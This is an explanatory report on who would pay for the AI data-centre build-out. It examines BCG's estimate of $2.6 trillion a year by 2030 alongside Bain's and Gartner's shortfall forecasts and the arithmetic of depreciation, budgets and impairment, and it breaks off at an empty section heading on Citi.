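# Who will pay for the AI build-out: BCG's estimate of $2.6 trillion a year by 2030

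## What BCG estimated and how AI data centres are paid for

The AI build-out is the construction of data centres, with their chips and power supply, to train and run AI models. Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, estimates that by 2030 AI users would have to spend about $2.6 trillion a year for the companies behind it to cover their costs and give their investors a return. *Who pays for AI's $2.6 trillion build-out?* (Estrada, 2026), published in the business magazine Fortune on 3 November 2026, credits the estimate to the BCG Institute, the name under which the firm publishes this kind of research.

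BCG's estimate covers end-market spending, which is what the final users of AI pay for it, and excludes payments between suppliers. Estrada reports that BCG divides the total among four groups.

| Who would pay | Billions of dollars a year by 2030 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 1,800 | 70% |
| Consumers | 366 | 14% |
| Hyperscalers, for their own use | 204 | 8% |
| Emerging technologies such as physical AI | 200 | 8% |
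| Total | 2,570 | 100% |

The parts come to $2.57 trillion, so the headline number is the same sum with a little rounding.

One of the two small lines covers computing power that hyperscalers keep for themselves, for instance to choose which advertisements people see. Hyperscalers are the few companies that run the largest data centres, among them Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. No outside customer is billed for this computing power, so the hyperscaler covers the cost as its own final user. The other small line is physical AI, which means AI that controls robots, vehicles and other machines.

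The estimate covers the whole world except China, but the costs fall mainly in the United States, where most of the new capacity is being built. So when a bank in Frankfurt buys an AI service, its spending counts towards paying for a data centre in Virginia. BCG's total is therefore not directly comparable with forecasts for American spending alone or for a world that includes China.

### Yearly spending and the cost of construction

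BCG estimates that customers would have to pay $2.6 trillion every year. Fortune's headline is easily misread as giving the total cost of the build-out.

For construction, Belt and Thomas (2026), in *Is AI Computing Power Becoming a Commodity?*, a BCG article published in July, assume $3.6 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure from 2026 through 2030. They put the high end of analysts' projections at $6 trillion. That averages between $720 billion and $1.2 trillion a year over the five years. The lower figure may already be too low. According to Alvarez & Marsal's *Rise of the Neoscalers* (2026), the five largest American hyperscalers have together told investors to expect more than $750 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 alone.

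Under BCG's estimates, customers would pay $2.6 trillion in 2030 alone, more than 70% of what five years of building the data centres would cost. That money also has to cover developing the models and running the data centres, and leave a return for investors, who by then will have waited several years.

The $1.8 trillion is what the AI industry would need from companies, and BCG is not forecasting that they will spend it. Estrada's text makes this clear, but a caption in Fortune has BCG estimating that companies "would cover" the amount, which sounds like a prediction. Clark O'Niell, who leads BCG's work on AI, infrastructure and cyber, told Estrada that the $2.6 trillion was achievable "but it's not guaranteed." BCG illustrates one way companies could find their share, partly by moving money within their technology budgets (their planned annual spending on software, hardware, cloud services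 and IT services) and partly by enlarging those budgets.

### Where a customer's dollar goes

Suppose an insurance company pays one dollar for an AI service that reads claims. The seller is a model developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which trains AI models and sells their use. Developers increasingly charge for each token, a small piece of text, that the model reads or writes. Belt and Thomas give the example of Anthropic, which in April 2026 began moving its business customers to a base fee of $20 per user plus a charge per token.

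Every token takes computing power, or compute, to produce. Copenhagen Economics (2026) defines compute as specialised hardware that can perform many operations in parallel. A developer needs it to build a model and again each time somebody uses the model. Developers can own the hardware or rent it through the cloud, and renting is common among the leading ones, so a good part of what the insurer pays goes on to a cloud provider, often a hyperscaler.

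The cloud provider has its own costs. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) lists what AI systems physically require: data centres, power infrastructure, cooling systems, network equipment and specialised chips. The provider pays the makers of all these, buys electricity, and owes a return to the lenders and shareholders who put up money before there was any revenue. The dollar the insurer paid is now split among many recipients.

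Anthropic's accounts show the proportions in a real case. The company published them in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October ahead of a public sale of shares. Drawing on that document, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and that its compute and infrastructure costs equalled 55% of that, or about $9 billion. A year earlier, these costs were about twice the company's revenue, so customers' money could have covered at most half of them. The rest had to come from other sources, chiefly investors.

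For a while, a chip maker or cloud provider can report excellent sales even though the final users of AI have paid for only a fraction of them. Healthy supplier revenue is therefore weak evidence that the build-out is paying for itself. J.P. Morgan notes that infrastructure suppliers have earned most of the income from AI so far, and that income from end users is still early and uneven.

AI developers also make firmer commitments than their customers do. Developers reserve compute long before they know how much they will need, because they may otherwise have too little. Belt and Thomas report that buyers commit to roughly 92% of new data-centre capacity before it is built. Anthropic's plans include data centres of its own and up to $567 billion of spending on compute, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. If demand slows, the developer will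 be hurt first. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while many of its compute bills will fall due regardless.

### Why only the last payment counts

Adding up the revenue of every company in the AI economy counts some of the same money more than once. In half a year, Anthropic's customers paid it $16.3 billion, and Anthropic spent about $9 billion on compute and infrastructure. Adding the two gives about $25 billion, even though customers paid only $16.3 billion. Including what cloud providers then paid chip makers raises the total further. The $9 billion is real revenue for the firms that received it, but it came largely from Anthropic's customers.

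Zinner found that some of the companies Anthropic pays are also among its shareholders and lenders. A supplier can invest in a developer and get the money back when the developer buys from it. Counting only what final users pay keeps this circular spending out of the total.

In BCG's own July article, Belt and Thomas project that the "AI compute market" will grow from $360 billion in 2025 to roughly $2.3 trillion in 2030. This is a different quantity from the $2.6 trillion, though the two are easy to confuse. It adds together chips, the rental of computing power, and the tokens that end users consume. Belt and Thomas do not print the size of each component, but they expect that traders and clever buyers could capture 3% to 4% of the market's value each year, and they give that gain separately for each component. Dividing each gain by that percentage gives about $1.1 trillion for tokens, $800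 billion for rental and $400 billion for chips.

Much of the rental money is also counted in the token line, and much of the chip money is also counted in the rental line. This double counting doesn't matter for the article's purpose, because Belt and Thomas want to know how much there is to gain from better trading, and people can trade at every stage. But the $2.6 trillion total would be far too high as a measure of what final users pay. That figure would be the $1.1 trillion for tokens plus part of the rental money, because some renters, such as biotech companies, use the computing power themselves.

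The difference between that and $2.6 trillion can't be read as a shortfall, because the July figure is a projection of a market and the November figure is a requirement that covers more than tokens. The $2.3 trillion and $2.6 trillion estimates also don't confirm each other.

### From construction costs to required revenue

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting assets such as buildings and chips. A company pays for an asset at the start but deducts the cost from its profits gradually over the asset's useful life, which is the number of years it expects the asset to earn money.

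Microsoft had $41 billion of capital expenditure, not all of it for AI, in the quarter that ended in June 2026, according to *The AI build-out is costing hundreds of billions. Who is paying?* (Nordqvist, 2026). About two-thirds, or $27 billion, went on equipment with a short life, mainly processors, and most of the rest on longer-lived assets such as data centres. BCG assumes that AI chips last five years on average, which would make the $27 billion a yearly charge of about $5.5 billion. If the chips earned money for only three years, the charge would rise to $9 billion, and customers would have to bring in the difference each year to cover the same purchase. The charge for buildings is smaller. If $14 billion were spread over a plausible life of twenty years, it would be $700 million a year.

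Useful life is therefore one of the assumptions that affect the result most, and it is partly a guess. A chip may still work after five years but earn less than its electricity costs, because new generations arrive about every two years. The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, shows how hard useful life is to predict. Belt and Thomas put the price at about $8 an hour at its peak in early 2024, $1.96 by late 2025, and $2.64 in April 2026. An owner who extrapolated from the first two figures would have written the chip off too early.

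Companies can pay for data centres with their own cash or lease them. Microsoft could fund a lot of spending itself, because it had $55.4 billion of operating cash flow in the same quarter, which is the cash from running the business before capital expenditure. It also leases data centres, an arrangement in which a specialist developer raises the money and the technology company pays it back over the years. Nordqvist explains that a finance lease usually counts as capital expenditure and an operating lease usually does not, although both commit the company to large future payments. Capital expenditure alone can therefore understate what a company has promised to pay.

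Required revenue is the sum of the yearly charge for chips and buildings, the cost of electricity and staff, the cost of developing models, and a return for investors. J.P. Morgan calculates that the industry could need $650 billion of revenue a year, equal to $35 a month from every iPhone user, to earn a 10% return on current AI investments. BCG's total is four times as large, at least partly because it is for 2030 and includes data centres that do not exist yet. Engineers measure a data centre's capacity by the electric power it can draw, in gigawatts (one gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts), and BCG estimates that each new gigawatt must earn about $15 billion in revenue.

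Required revenue is calculated from costs, whereas a forecast would start from what customers buy now, how fast their purchases are growing and what they can afford. The two can therefore move independently. If chips become cheaper, required revenue falls even when demand has not changed, and if builders cancel half of their planned sites, it falls a great deal. The industry need not collapse if customers spend less than $2.6 trillion in 2030, because it could build less, or its investors could accept a lower return or a loss. Investors can't choose freely among these options, however, because once the chips are in place most of the money has been spent and only the running costs can still be saved.

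### BCG's own interest

BCG earns its revenue from the companies whose budgets it is discussing. *11 News von The Boston Consulting Group* (2026), a collection of BCG's German press releases, reports that the firm's revenue has grown by 7% to $14.4 billion and that it is working with Anthropic on a social-impact initiative. In *The Agentic Leadership Playbook* (Tucker, 2026), BCG advises finance chiefs on how to fund AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and how to prove that the agents pay off. In a July press release, BCG told companies that the decisive window for investing in AI was now open.

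O'Niell's comments to Estrada sound similar. He said a company should ask what falling behind could cost, as well as whether AI brings an immediate return. Estrada answers that this can be a legitimate concern but is no substitute for a business case, which seems right, especially when the warning comes from a firm that sells help with catching up. But O'Niell also advises most companies against long-term commitments to a fixed price per token, because prices keep falling, and model developers probably wouldn't have wanted him to give that advice.

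BCG's conflict of interest is more relevant to some of its claims than to others. A required revenue of $2.6 trillion is unflattering to the AI industry, and a firm that only wanted to encourage spending had little reason to publish so large a number. The claim that companies can find $1.8 trillion of it is much more closely tied to the services BCG sells.

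## BCG's case that company budgets can cover the cost

Companies already spend trillions of dollars a year on technology. BCG argues that they could redirect some of that money and add to it to supply the $1.8 trillion a year that the AI industry would need from them. In its summary of the study, dated 29 October 2026, BCG calls the full $2.6 trillion "feasible".

In an illustrative scenario Estrada describes, companies would move $857 billion a year from existing technology budgets into AI and add $937 billion of new spending. Those budgets would then be about 13% larger than the market research firm International Data Corporation (IDC) forecasts, and AI's share of them would rise from 5% today to 25% in 2030.

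### The forecast behind the 13%

The 13% is an increase over IDC's forecast for 2030, not over what companies spend now. Estrada doesn't give the forecast in dollars, but it can be calculated from the other figures. The calculations from here on use the published numbers and are not BCG's own. The two parts of the scenario add up to $1,794 billion. If $937 billion is 13% of that forecast, the forecast is about $7.2 trillion and the enlarged budget about $8.1 trillion.

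BCG's baseline of $7.2 trillion in 2030 is probably one of IDC's narrower spending totals, perhaps from a later edition with higher figures. Minton (2025), writing for IDC, put worldwide IT spending at $4.25 trillion in 2025, or almost $7 trillion with telecoms and business services included. The wider total would match BCG's figure only if it almost stopped growing. The narrower one would need to grow 11% a year, and IDC's *The AI Supercycle* (2026) forecasts 9.4% for 2026. *Global ICT Spend to Reach $4 Trillion in 2026* (Minonne and Siviero, 2026) excludes consumers and forecasts more than $6 trillion by 2029. That suggests about $7 trillion in 2030, though rather less without China, which BCG excludes.

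If so, the forecast already has budgets growing by more than half before BCG adds anything. Minton's figure plus 9.4% growth gives about $4.65 trillion for 2026, and the scenario then looks like this:

| | 2026, billions of dollars | 2030 in BCG's scenario, billions of dollars | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 230 | 1,790 | 67% |
| All other technology | 4,420 | 6,350 | 9.5% |
| Total | 4,650 | 8,140 | 15% |

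If companies moved $857 billion to AI, they would still spend over 40% more on other technology than they do today, though less than IDC expects. A company that now spends $100 million on technology, including $5 million on AI, would spend $175 million in 2030, with about $39 million for AI and $136 million for the rest. This is probably the best point in BCG's favour, and the phrase "existing technology budgets" makes it easy to miss.

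But some of the growth in IDC's forecast comes from spending on the build-out itself. Minton says IDC had raised its 2025 forecast seven months in a row, partly because service providers were investing aggressively in AI infrastructure. IDC counts a cloud provider's server orders as IT spending, but an insurance company can't redirect that money to buy AI services. If BCG left such orders in its baseline, the budgets that AI customers control are smaller than $7.2 trillion, and both the 13% and the 25% are too low.

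*IT Spending Pulse*, a BCG survey (Fabbri, O'Niell and colleagues, 2025), found that technology buyers expected to increase their spending by 3.6% in 2026, well under half the rate IDC forecasts for the whole market. At 3.6% a year, spending would grow from $4.65 trillion to only $5.4 trillion by 2030, and $1.8 trillion would be a third of that. A single bad year could also lower the baseline. IDC's downside scenario, drawn up after war in the Middle East, has spending growing by 5.9% in 2026. Even with normal growth afterwards, that would take about $230 billion off the 2030 forecast, a quarter of the new money in BCG's scenario.

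It is unclear what the 25% is a share of. The scenario's $1,794 billion is 25% of IDC's implied forecast but only 22% of the enlarged budget, and rounding in the 13% is too small to explain the gap. Estrada's wording suggests the enlarged budget, while the arithmetic fits the forecast. BCG may instead be adding the $1,794 billion to what companies already spend on AI. A quarter of $8.1 trillion is about $2.04 trillion, which exceeds the scenario's two parts by roughly today's AI spending. That reading is hard to reconcile with $1.8 trillion being everything companies would pay, so the forecast is the more likely base. The choice of base changes AI's share by three percentage points but doesn't affect the basic argument.

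### How fast AI spending would have to grow

Raising AI from 5% to 25% of company budgets in four years would require AI spending to grow about 67% a year, or 50% if the budgets themselves did not grow. (Starting from Minonne and Siviero's total without China, the required rate is 77%.) At 67%, companies' AI spending would rise from $230 billion this year to roughly $390 billion, $650 billion, $1,080 billion and $1,790 billion in the next four. The increase in the last year alone would be three times what they spend on AI now.

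Spending is now rising that fast. Minonne and Siviero expect the market for AI platforms to grow by more than 70% in 2026. BCG's *Today's High-Stakes Push on AI* (2026), which describes a survey of nearly 2,400 executives, reports that corporate AI spending is set to double this year. BCG's case therefore requires spending to keep growing at its present pace until 2030, even as the base gets bigger.

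Companies would fall short even if growth in their spending slowed gradually. If spending grew by 70% in 2027 and the growth rate then fell by ten percentage points a year, to 40% in 2030, companies would spend $1.3 trillion that year, nearly $500 billion less than the industry would need from them. Falling prices also make the target harder to reach. If the price of a token halved every year, companies would have to more than triple their use each year for their spending to rise by 67%. O'Niell reasonably called the $2.6 trillion achievable but not guaranteed. Estrada says weaker-than-expected demand could cause price wars and losses for model developers and data-centre operators.

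BCG projects slower growth than this for the AI computing market. Belt and Thomas expect it to rise to about $2.3 trillion, which works out to 45% a year. If companies' AI spending grew from $230 billion at the same rate, it would reach only $1 trillion by 2030. Customers' spending should grow faster than the computing market, because investors still pay for part of the computing that developers use today, and customers would have to take over that share. But even if the computing projection is correct, BCG still has to show that companies will pay a much larger share of the cost.

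### What companies would give up

Estrada doesn't say which purchases companies would cut to pay for AI. The $857 billion is about 12% of IDC's implied forecast for 2030, more than companies could save by cancelling a few unused subscriptions.

Outsourced IT services look the most exposed to cuts. John-David Lovelock, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in an article carried by longform.social that many technology chiefs have turned to their services budgets for savings because AI is so expensive. They also expect service firms to use AI themselves and pass on the savings. New Kerala's *Enterprise IT Spending Slows as Firms Weigh AI Impact* (2026) reports similar pressure on services in a Goldman Sachs survey. Customers also don't seem very attached to these suppliers. In the survey by Fabbri and colleagues, 48% of buyers were satisfied with general-purpose service providers, against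 nearly 80% for digital platforms, and they complained of unexpectedly high costs and productivity gains that never came.

Software is a bigger target, at more than a third of the spending that Minonne and Siviero count, or over $1.3 trillion in 2026. But more than a third of software spending goes to things that are hard to cut: security, production systems and the programs that run a company's finances and supplies. Fabbri and colleagues found renewed investment in such core systems, because companies need them to use AI well. Buyers were cutting stand-alone analytics software, as broader AI products took over its functions, and buying security tools from fewer vendors.

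Companies can free up less money for AI from their hardware budgets. Minonne and Siviero expect hardware spending to grow faster than any other category in 2026. Lovelock's figures show buyers putting off purchases of PCs and laptops because memory has become so expensive, but companies that postpone these purchases still have to make them eventually.

The analytics example suggests that part of the rise to 25% could come from relabelling. When a vendor adds AI features to a product and the customer renews, the spending is counted as AI instead of software, even though nobody decided to move it. The renewal helps to pay for a data centre only to the extent that the vendor spends the money on computing power. For a hyperscaler that also sells ordinary software, such as Microsoft, some AI revenue would replace revenue it already had.

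Bain & Company (2025), another consulting firm, estimated that the computing power needed to meet demand in 2030 would require $2 trillion of annual revenue. Bain found that the world would still be $800 billion short even if American companies moved their entire on-premises computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested what AI saved them. BCG's $937 billion of new spending is not far from that amount, though the totals cover different things and some of the resemblance may be chance. Neither firm found enough money in existing budgets, but BCG assumed that companies would pay the remainder, while Bain reported it as a shortfall.

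That new money has to come from outside the technology budget, through higher sales, savings on wages and other costs, or profits. Faster work doesn't automatically produce those savings. An employee who finishes a report in half the time still draws a full salary, and the company saves nothing until it gives that person other useful work or employs fewer people. BCG says in a presentation on cutting costs with AI that turning productivity into lower costs takes deliberate action.

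Some of the increase may be unplanned. In a weekly briefing, BCG warns that an AI session that runs twice as long can cost four times as much, and cites an IDC projection that the 1,000 largest companies will underestimate their AI infrastructure costs by as much as 30% through 2027. Such overruns would count towards the $937 billion, at least until finance chiefs limited usage.

### The cost of falling behind

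Moving money between budgets is partly a technical matter, but each company's board has to approve its share of the $937 billion in new spending. O'Niell told Estrada that finance chiefs should bring boards evidence of productivity gains, lower costs, new revenue or competitive advantage. He also advised weighing the cost of falling behind, because ordinary calculations of return can miss some strategic benefits.

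This argument contains a sound idea. A company deciding whether to buy AI often compares the profits it expects afterwards with its present ones. But if its rivals are buying AI, its present profits may not last without it, and the right comparison is with what it would earn as the only firm without AI. An investment that doesn't seem to raise profits above their present level can then be worth making because it keeps them from falling.

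Suppose two insurers each make a profit of $100 million a year. AI costs $10 million a year, and if only one insurer uses it, that insurer wins business worth $15 million in profit from the other.

| | Profit of insurer A, millions of dollars | Profit of insurer B, millions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Neither buys AI | 100 | 100 |
| Only A buys AI | 105 | 85 |
| Both buy AI | 90 | 90 |

Insurers A and B are each $5 million better off buying AI, whatever the other does, so O'Niell's advice is correct for each of them and both buy it. Their gains then cancel out, and the added cost leaves each $10 million poorer than if neither had bought it.

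If AI also saves each insurer $12 million in handling claims, each earns $102 million when both buy, and the spending pays for itself even though neither has gained on the other. In a competitive market, however, the insurers may have to pass the saving on to customers through lower premiums. A water company with a local monopoly, by contrast, loses nothing when a water company elsewhere buys AI, because its customers can't leave. Buying AI too makes sense only if its own savings exceed the price.

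A board therefore needs two estimates: how much profit the company would lose if only its rivals had AI, and how much AI would earn if everybody had it. Both are hard to make, but they are amounts of money and belong in a business case. Estrada's objection holds when a company cites the fear of falling behind instead of estimating the loss. BCG (2026) comes close to her position in an article about the value of technology, where it rejects a single measure of return but also warns against moving so fast that investment decisions "depend on faith".

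Much also depends on whether an early lead lasts. Fabbri and colleagues found that companies with more experience of generative AI reported more than twice the return of less experienced ones, while beginners more often reported unclear or negative returns. If that experience takes years to build, a latecomer can't buy it. But AI prices keep falling, so a company that waits a year may get a better model for less money.

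BCG's evidence that the leaders are pulling away is weaker than it looks. Its presentation reports that the most advanced companies have operating margins 1.6 times those of their peers and a return on invested capital 2.7 times as high. But profitable, well-run companies can afford more AI and are probably better at using it, so their margins may explain their AI spending rather than the reverse. The presentation also reports that 60% of companies see no material gains despite substantial investment and that only 5% generate value from AI at scale, so spending has so far done little to keep most companies from falling behind.

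Some of the spending already looks like the wasteful kind of race. Belt and Thomas cite data from the firm Cast.AI showing that companies use as little as 5% of the capacity of some AI chip clusters they rent or own. A model developer may have good reason to reserve more capacity than it turns out to need, but it is much harder to see what an ordinary company gains from leaving 95% of a cluster's capacity unused. BCG's weekly briefing describes a related habit, "token maxxing", in which companies try to maximise their use of AI for its own sake and give staff an incentive to game the numbers.

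Executives may also fear falling behind more than their shareholders should. In the survey behind BCG's *Today's High-Stakes Push on AI*, half of chief executives said their job depended on whether their company got AI right. A chief executive who is wrong to hold back alone will probably lose their job, but one who overspends along with the whole industry is less likely to be singled out for blame. Boards can correct for this, and Tucker observes that they are now asking what AI can return. But their advisers sometimes have an interest in the decision. BCG has partnerships with OpenAI and Microsoft, which both earn more when companies decide they must spend on AI now.

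AI suppliers' immediate revenue doesn't depend on why companies buy. In the example, they collect $20 million from the two insurers whether each insurer ends the year with $90 million or $102 million. Companies buying out of fear could therefore supply part of the $1.8 trillion even if they got nothing for it, and this spending might last for some time, because neither insurer gains by stopping alone. But insurers that end the year with $90 million have less to spend the next year, and BCG's scenario requires companies to raise their AI spending by about two-thirds every year until 2030.

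## Forecasts that AI revenue will fall short, and forecasts that it will not

BCG thinks companies can find the $1.8 trillion. In the month before it published, Bain and Gartner both concluded that foreseeable revenue falls far short of what the build-out would need. The bank Citi is more hopeful and has raised its revenue forecast several times since 2025.

### Bain's requirement of $6 trillion a year

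Writing for Bain, Quinn (2026) argues in *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* that AI must do more than boost productivity to justify the investment. Dina (2026) sets out the calculation in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*. Bain expects that spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion a year by 2031, covering new data centres and upgrades to the chips, memory and networking in existing ones. It assumes that capital expenditure is about 25% of the industry's revenue, as it tends to be among cloud providers, so revenue would have to reach $6 trillion a year. The 25% is a rule of thumb, and a different ratio could change the result by trillions of dollars.

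The spending forecast is fairly cautious. Bain estimates that capital expenditure by Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle could reach $780 billion in 2026, nearly five times the 2023 figure. Kobie (2026) points out in *Here's how AI could pay for itself* that some of this spending has nothing to do with AI. Even so, spending would need to grow only 14% a year to get from $780 billion to $1.5 trillion in five years.

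The revenue is much harder to imagine. Talking Points Memo's *Bain & Company Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue's Gonna Come From* compares it with Gartner's forecast that worldwide spending on all information technology will be just under $6.4 trillion in 2026. AI alone would have to earn almost that much. Bain itself compares the revenue with the world economy, whose yearly growth rate would have to rise by about one percentage point.

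Bain thinks today's uses of AI could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Companies would pay $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion of that for help with software development, sales, marketing, customer service and IT. Consumer subscriptions and advertising would bring in another $200 billion to $400 billion. The total would still be $4.2 trillion to $4.8 trillion short of the $6 trillion a year the industry would need. Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* rightly adds that the $6 trillion is a requirement and that the industry may never earn it.

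David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, complains that the debate is fixated on employee productivity. A company that buys AI to save labour won't pay more than the labour is worth to it, so the savings limit the price. That limit may still be well above today's technology budgets, because companies spend far more on wages than on software licences. Bain & Company's *Technology Report 2026* (2026) describes companies moving operating expenses from headcount to tokens. But Bain's upper estimate for these uses, $1.4 trillion, covers less than a quarter of the requirement.

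### Where the rest might come from

Bain names four further sources and gives sizes for three of them.

| Source of revenue | Billions of dollars a year by 2031 |
|---|---|
| Companies, existing uses | 1,000 to 1,400 |
| Consumers, existing uses | 200 to 400 |
| Chatbots that carry advertising | 100 to 200, or more |
| Autonomous vehicles and industrial automation | 400 |
| Physical AI | 900 |
| Sum of the above | 2,600 to 3,300 |
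| Products that do not exist yet | no estimate |
| Required | 6,000 |

Advertising, autonomous machines and physical AI add up to about $1.5 trillion at best, a little over a third of the missing $4.2 trillion. Products that nobody has invented would have to earn the remaining $2.7 trillion to $3.4 trillion, roughly half of the entire requirement. Kobie's figure of $4 trillion from "as yet unknown" applications overstates the problem, because Bain has named and sized about $1.5 trillion of it.

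Some of that $1.5 trillion is doubtful as well. Chatbots would earn advertising revenue by replacing much of web search, where Google already sells advertisements. If an advertiser moves its budget from Google's search page to Google's chatbot, AI revenue rises but Google has no more money for data centres than before. A new competitor such as OpenAI would gain revenue, but at Google's expense.

The $400 billion for autonomous machines covers self-driving cars, trucks and drones, and other industrial automation. Bain calls it an opportunity, and it is unclear how much would reach data centre owners. A driverless taxi fare also has to pay for the car, its insurance and its maintenance, and the car does much of its computing on board.

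Physical AI, at $900 billion, is the largest item with a figure. Bain includes robots, simulations and digital twins, which are detailed computer models of real machines or factories that engineers can test without building anything. The figure assumes that these tools cut the cost of manufacturing and of research and development by 10%. If the $900 billion is the saving itself, AI suppliers can't collect all of it, because manufacturers would have no reason to buy the tools if they had to pay out everything they saved. If suppliers kept a third, they would earn $300 billion, and the unexplained part of the requirement would grow by $600 billion.

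Bain's forecast relies on products still to come for half its total, and its examples include drug discovery, mental health support and new materials for batteries and chips. Talking Points Memo gives a fair defence of this approach, which is that in 1995 nobody could have listed all the businesses that the internet would make possible. But the products may come too late, a risk that Bain's analysts acknowledge: "The question is whether the applications arrive in time to pay for it." A new drug usually spends years in clinical trials, so one that AI helps to discover in 2028 will probably earn nothing by 2031. Investors in the internet faced the same problem, as several of the companies that laid its cables in the 1990s went bankrupt before enough traffic arrived to pay for them.

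### What changed between Bain's two reports

A year earlier, Bain had required only $2 trillion.

| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the estimate | 2030 | 2031 |
| Capital expenditure, billions of dollars a year | 500 | 1,500 |
| Required revenue, billions of dollars a year | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Revenue Bain could identify, billions of dollars a year | 1,200 | 1,200 to 1,800 |
| Shortfall, billions of dollars a year | 800 | 4,200 to 4,800 |

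Capital expenditure is 25% of required revenue in both reports, so required revenue tripled only because expected spending tripled. In 2025, Bain & Company expected technology executives to be spending about $500 billion by 2030. Five companies are on course to spend more than that in 2026, even if a good part of their $780 billion goes on other things.

Bain's higher spending forecast reflects a higher cost per gigawatt rather than more capacity. Bain & Company's *How Can We Meet AI's Insatiable Demand for Compute Power* (2025) estimated that the world could need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030. Bain's 2026 model has the industry adding nearly 150 gigawatts by then, at a cost of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion. The first figure measures demand and the second measures construction, so they needn't match. Spending $500 billion a year for five years, as in the 2025 report, would have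 bought 200 gigawatts at $12.5 billion each. The new model implies $33 billion to $43 billion each, and Kobie reports that Meta's 0.6-gigawatt Prometheus data centre cost about $24 billion, or $40 billion per gigawatt. Either Bain badly underestimated the price in 2025 or its $500 billion left out some of the equipment. The 2026 figure also includes upgrades to existing data centres, whereas the 2025 report described spending on new ones.

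Bain also changed how it measured the available revenue. In 2025 it counted what American companies could free up from their computing budgets and AI savings, and in 2026 it estimated what existing AI products could earn. The shortfalls of $800 billion and $4.2 trillion are therefore not directly comparable. Still, in a year when AI use grew very fast, Bain's estimate of the available revenue rose by at most 50%, while its estimate of the revenue needed tripled.

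### Gartner's $4.9 trillion gap

Unlike Bain, Gartner looks only at the companies that own AI data centres, and it adds up their revenue over several years instead of using a single year's. Gartner (2026) announced the results in a 14 October press release, which Gibson (2026) reproduces almost word for word in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*.

Gartner expects AI providers to spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. Owners would need cumulative revenue of $8.5 trillion through 2030 to cover announced capital spending, its financing costs and a 12% return on the money invested. Gartner assumes 12% is the hurdle rate, the lowest return at which investors consider a project worth funding. It forecasts at most $3.6 trillion in revenue attributable to AI data centres over that period, $4.9 trillion less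 than owners would need.

Gartner says infrastructure owners receive so little because most companies founded on AI sell models or applications without owning much hardware. It predicts that less than half of AI revenue will go to providers with significant infrastructure of their own. Hong (2026), in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*, reports that Gartner expects AI software, services and consumer products to bring in $4.4 trillion by 2030, with no more than 30% of it booked against the underlying investments.

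Those figures are consistent if the $4.4 trillion is revenue in 2030 alone and the $3.6 trillion is a total for all the years up to then. Otherwise they look inconsistent, because 30% of $4.4 trillion is only $1.3 trillion. On that reading, Gartner expects customers to spend far more on AI in 2030 than the $2.6 trillion BCG says the industry would need. Gartner's total probably includes a lot of ordinary software with AI features, which BCG may not count. But Gartner's pessimism is mostly about who gets the money rather than weak demand.

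The treatment of rent therefore matters a great deal. An asset-light developer such as Anthropic passes much of its customers' money on to the owners of data centres. Gartner's phrase "attributed to AI data centres" may already include this money, though the company's forecast for rented AI computing suggests that some might be left out. Gartner expects that market to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, while BCG's July projection implies about $800 billion for rental in 2030. The difference is so large that Gartner's category probably excludes the long contracts under which developers reserve capacity from hyperscalers. If the $3.6 trillion excludes them too, the gap is smaller than $4.9 trillion.

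### Spending exposed to impairment

In the same release, Gartner says over $3.5 trillion of this spending could be "exposed to impairment" by the end of 2030. An asset is impaired when it can no longer earn back its cost, and its owner must then write it down, lowering its value in the accounts and taking the loss (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). The warning applies only if AI providers keep spending at their current pace.

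A write-down differs from a shortfall in revenue. Suppose an owner buys chips for $100 million, expects them to last five years and wants a 12% return. The chips must earn about $27.7 million a year after running costs. The table shows the owner's position after three years if the chips earn less, ignoring interest on the income still to come.

| Millions of dollars | Chips earn 12 a year | Chips earn 22 a year |
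|---|---|---|
| Income missing so far for a 12% return | 47 | 17 |
| Value still in the accounts | 40 | 40 |
| Income expected in the last two years | 24 | 44 |
| Write-down | 16 | 0 |

At $22 million a year, the chips return just over 3%, far below the hurdle rate, but they earn back their cost, so the owner writes nothing down. At $12 million a year, the owner has to write down $16 million, a third of the missing income. The $4.9 trillion gap includes profits that investors hoped for and won't receive, while a write-down can only remove value still in the accounts.

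Gartner's gap is also partly a matter of timing. The $8.5 trillion is only about $1 trillion more than the $7.5 trillion that Hong gives for AI capital spending from 2025 through 2030, so it seems to include the full price of equipment bought as late as 2030. Chips installed that year will go on earning for several years, and their later income isn't in the $3.6 trillion. Gartner allows for this when it says that owners could reach a 12% return by the end of 2032 at the earliest. (On the other hand, its list of costs doesn't mention electricity or staff, which would make the gap larger.)

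If spending rose steadily to nearly $2 trillion in 2030, with two-thirds going on chips that last five years and the rest on assets that last twenty, owners would still have roughly $5 trillion of the $7.5 trillion on their books at the end of that year. Gartner's $3.5 trillion would be about 70% of that, and a loss that big would require most of the equipment to be nearly worthless. "Exposed" is therefore best read as the value of the assets at risk, which is more than owners should expect to lose. Hong's summary, that the spending "would have to be written down", is stronger than Gartner's wording.

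If spending stays on its present course, the exposed amount would pass $4 trillion through 2032. Hart (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030*, identifies the underlying research as "Prepare for AI Market Consolidation". Gartner thinks hyperscalers could sustain their AI investments for years with other income, but it predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds, smaller companies that rent out computing power built for AI, will stop operating independently by 2030. Customers could still buy AI services, but from fewer suppliers.

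### Citi's more hopeful forecast

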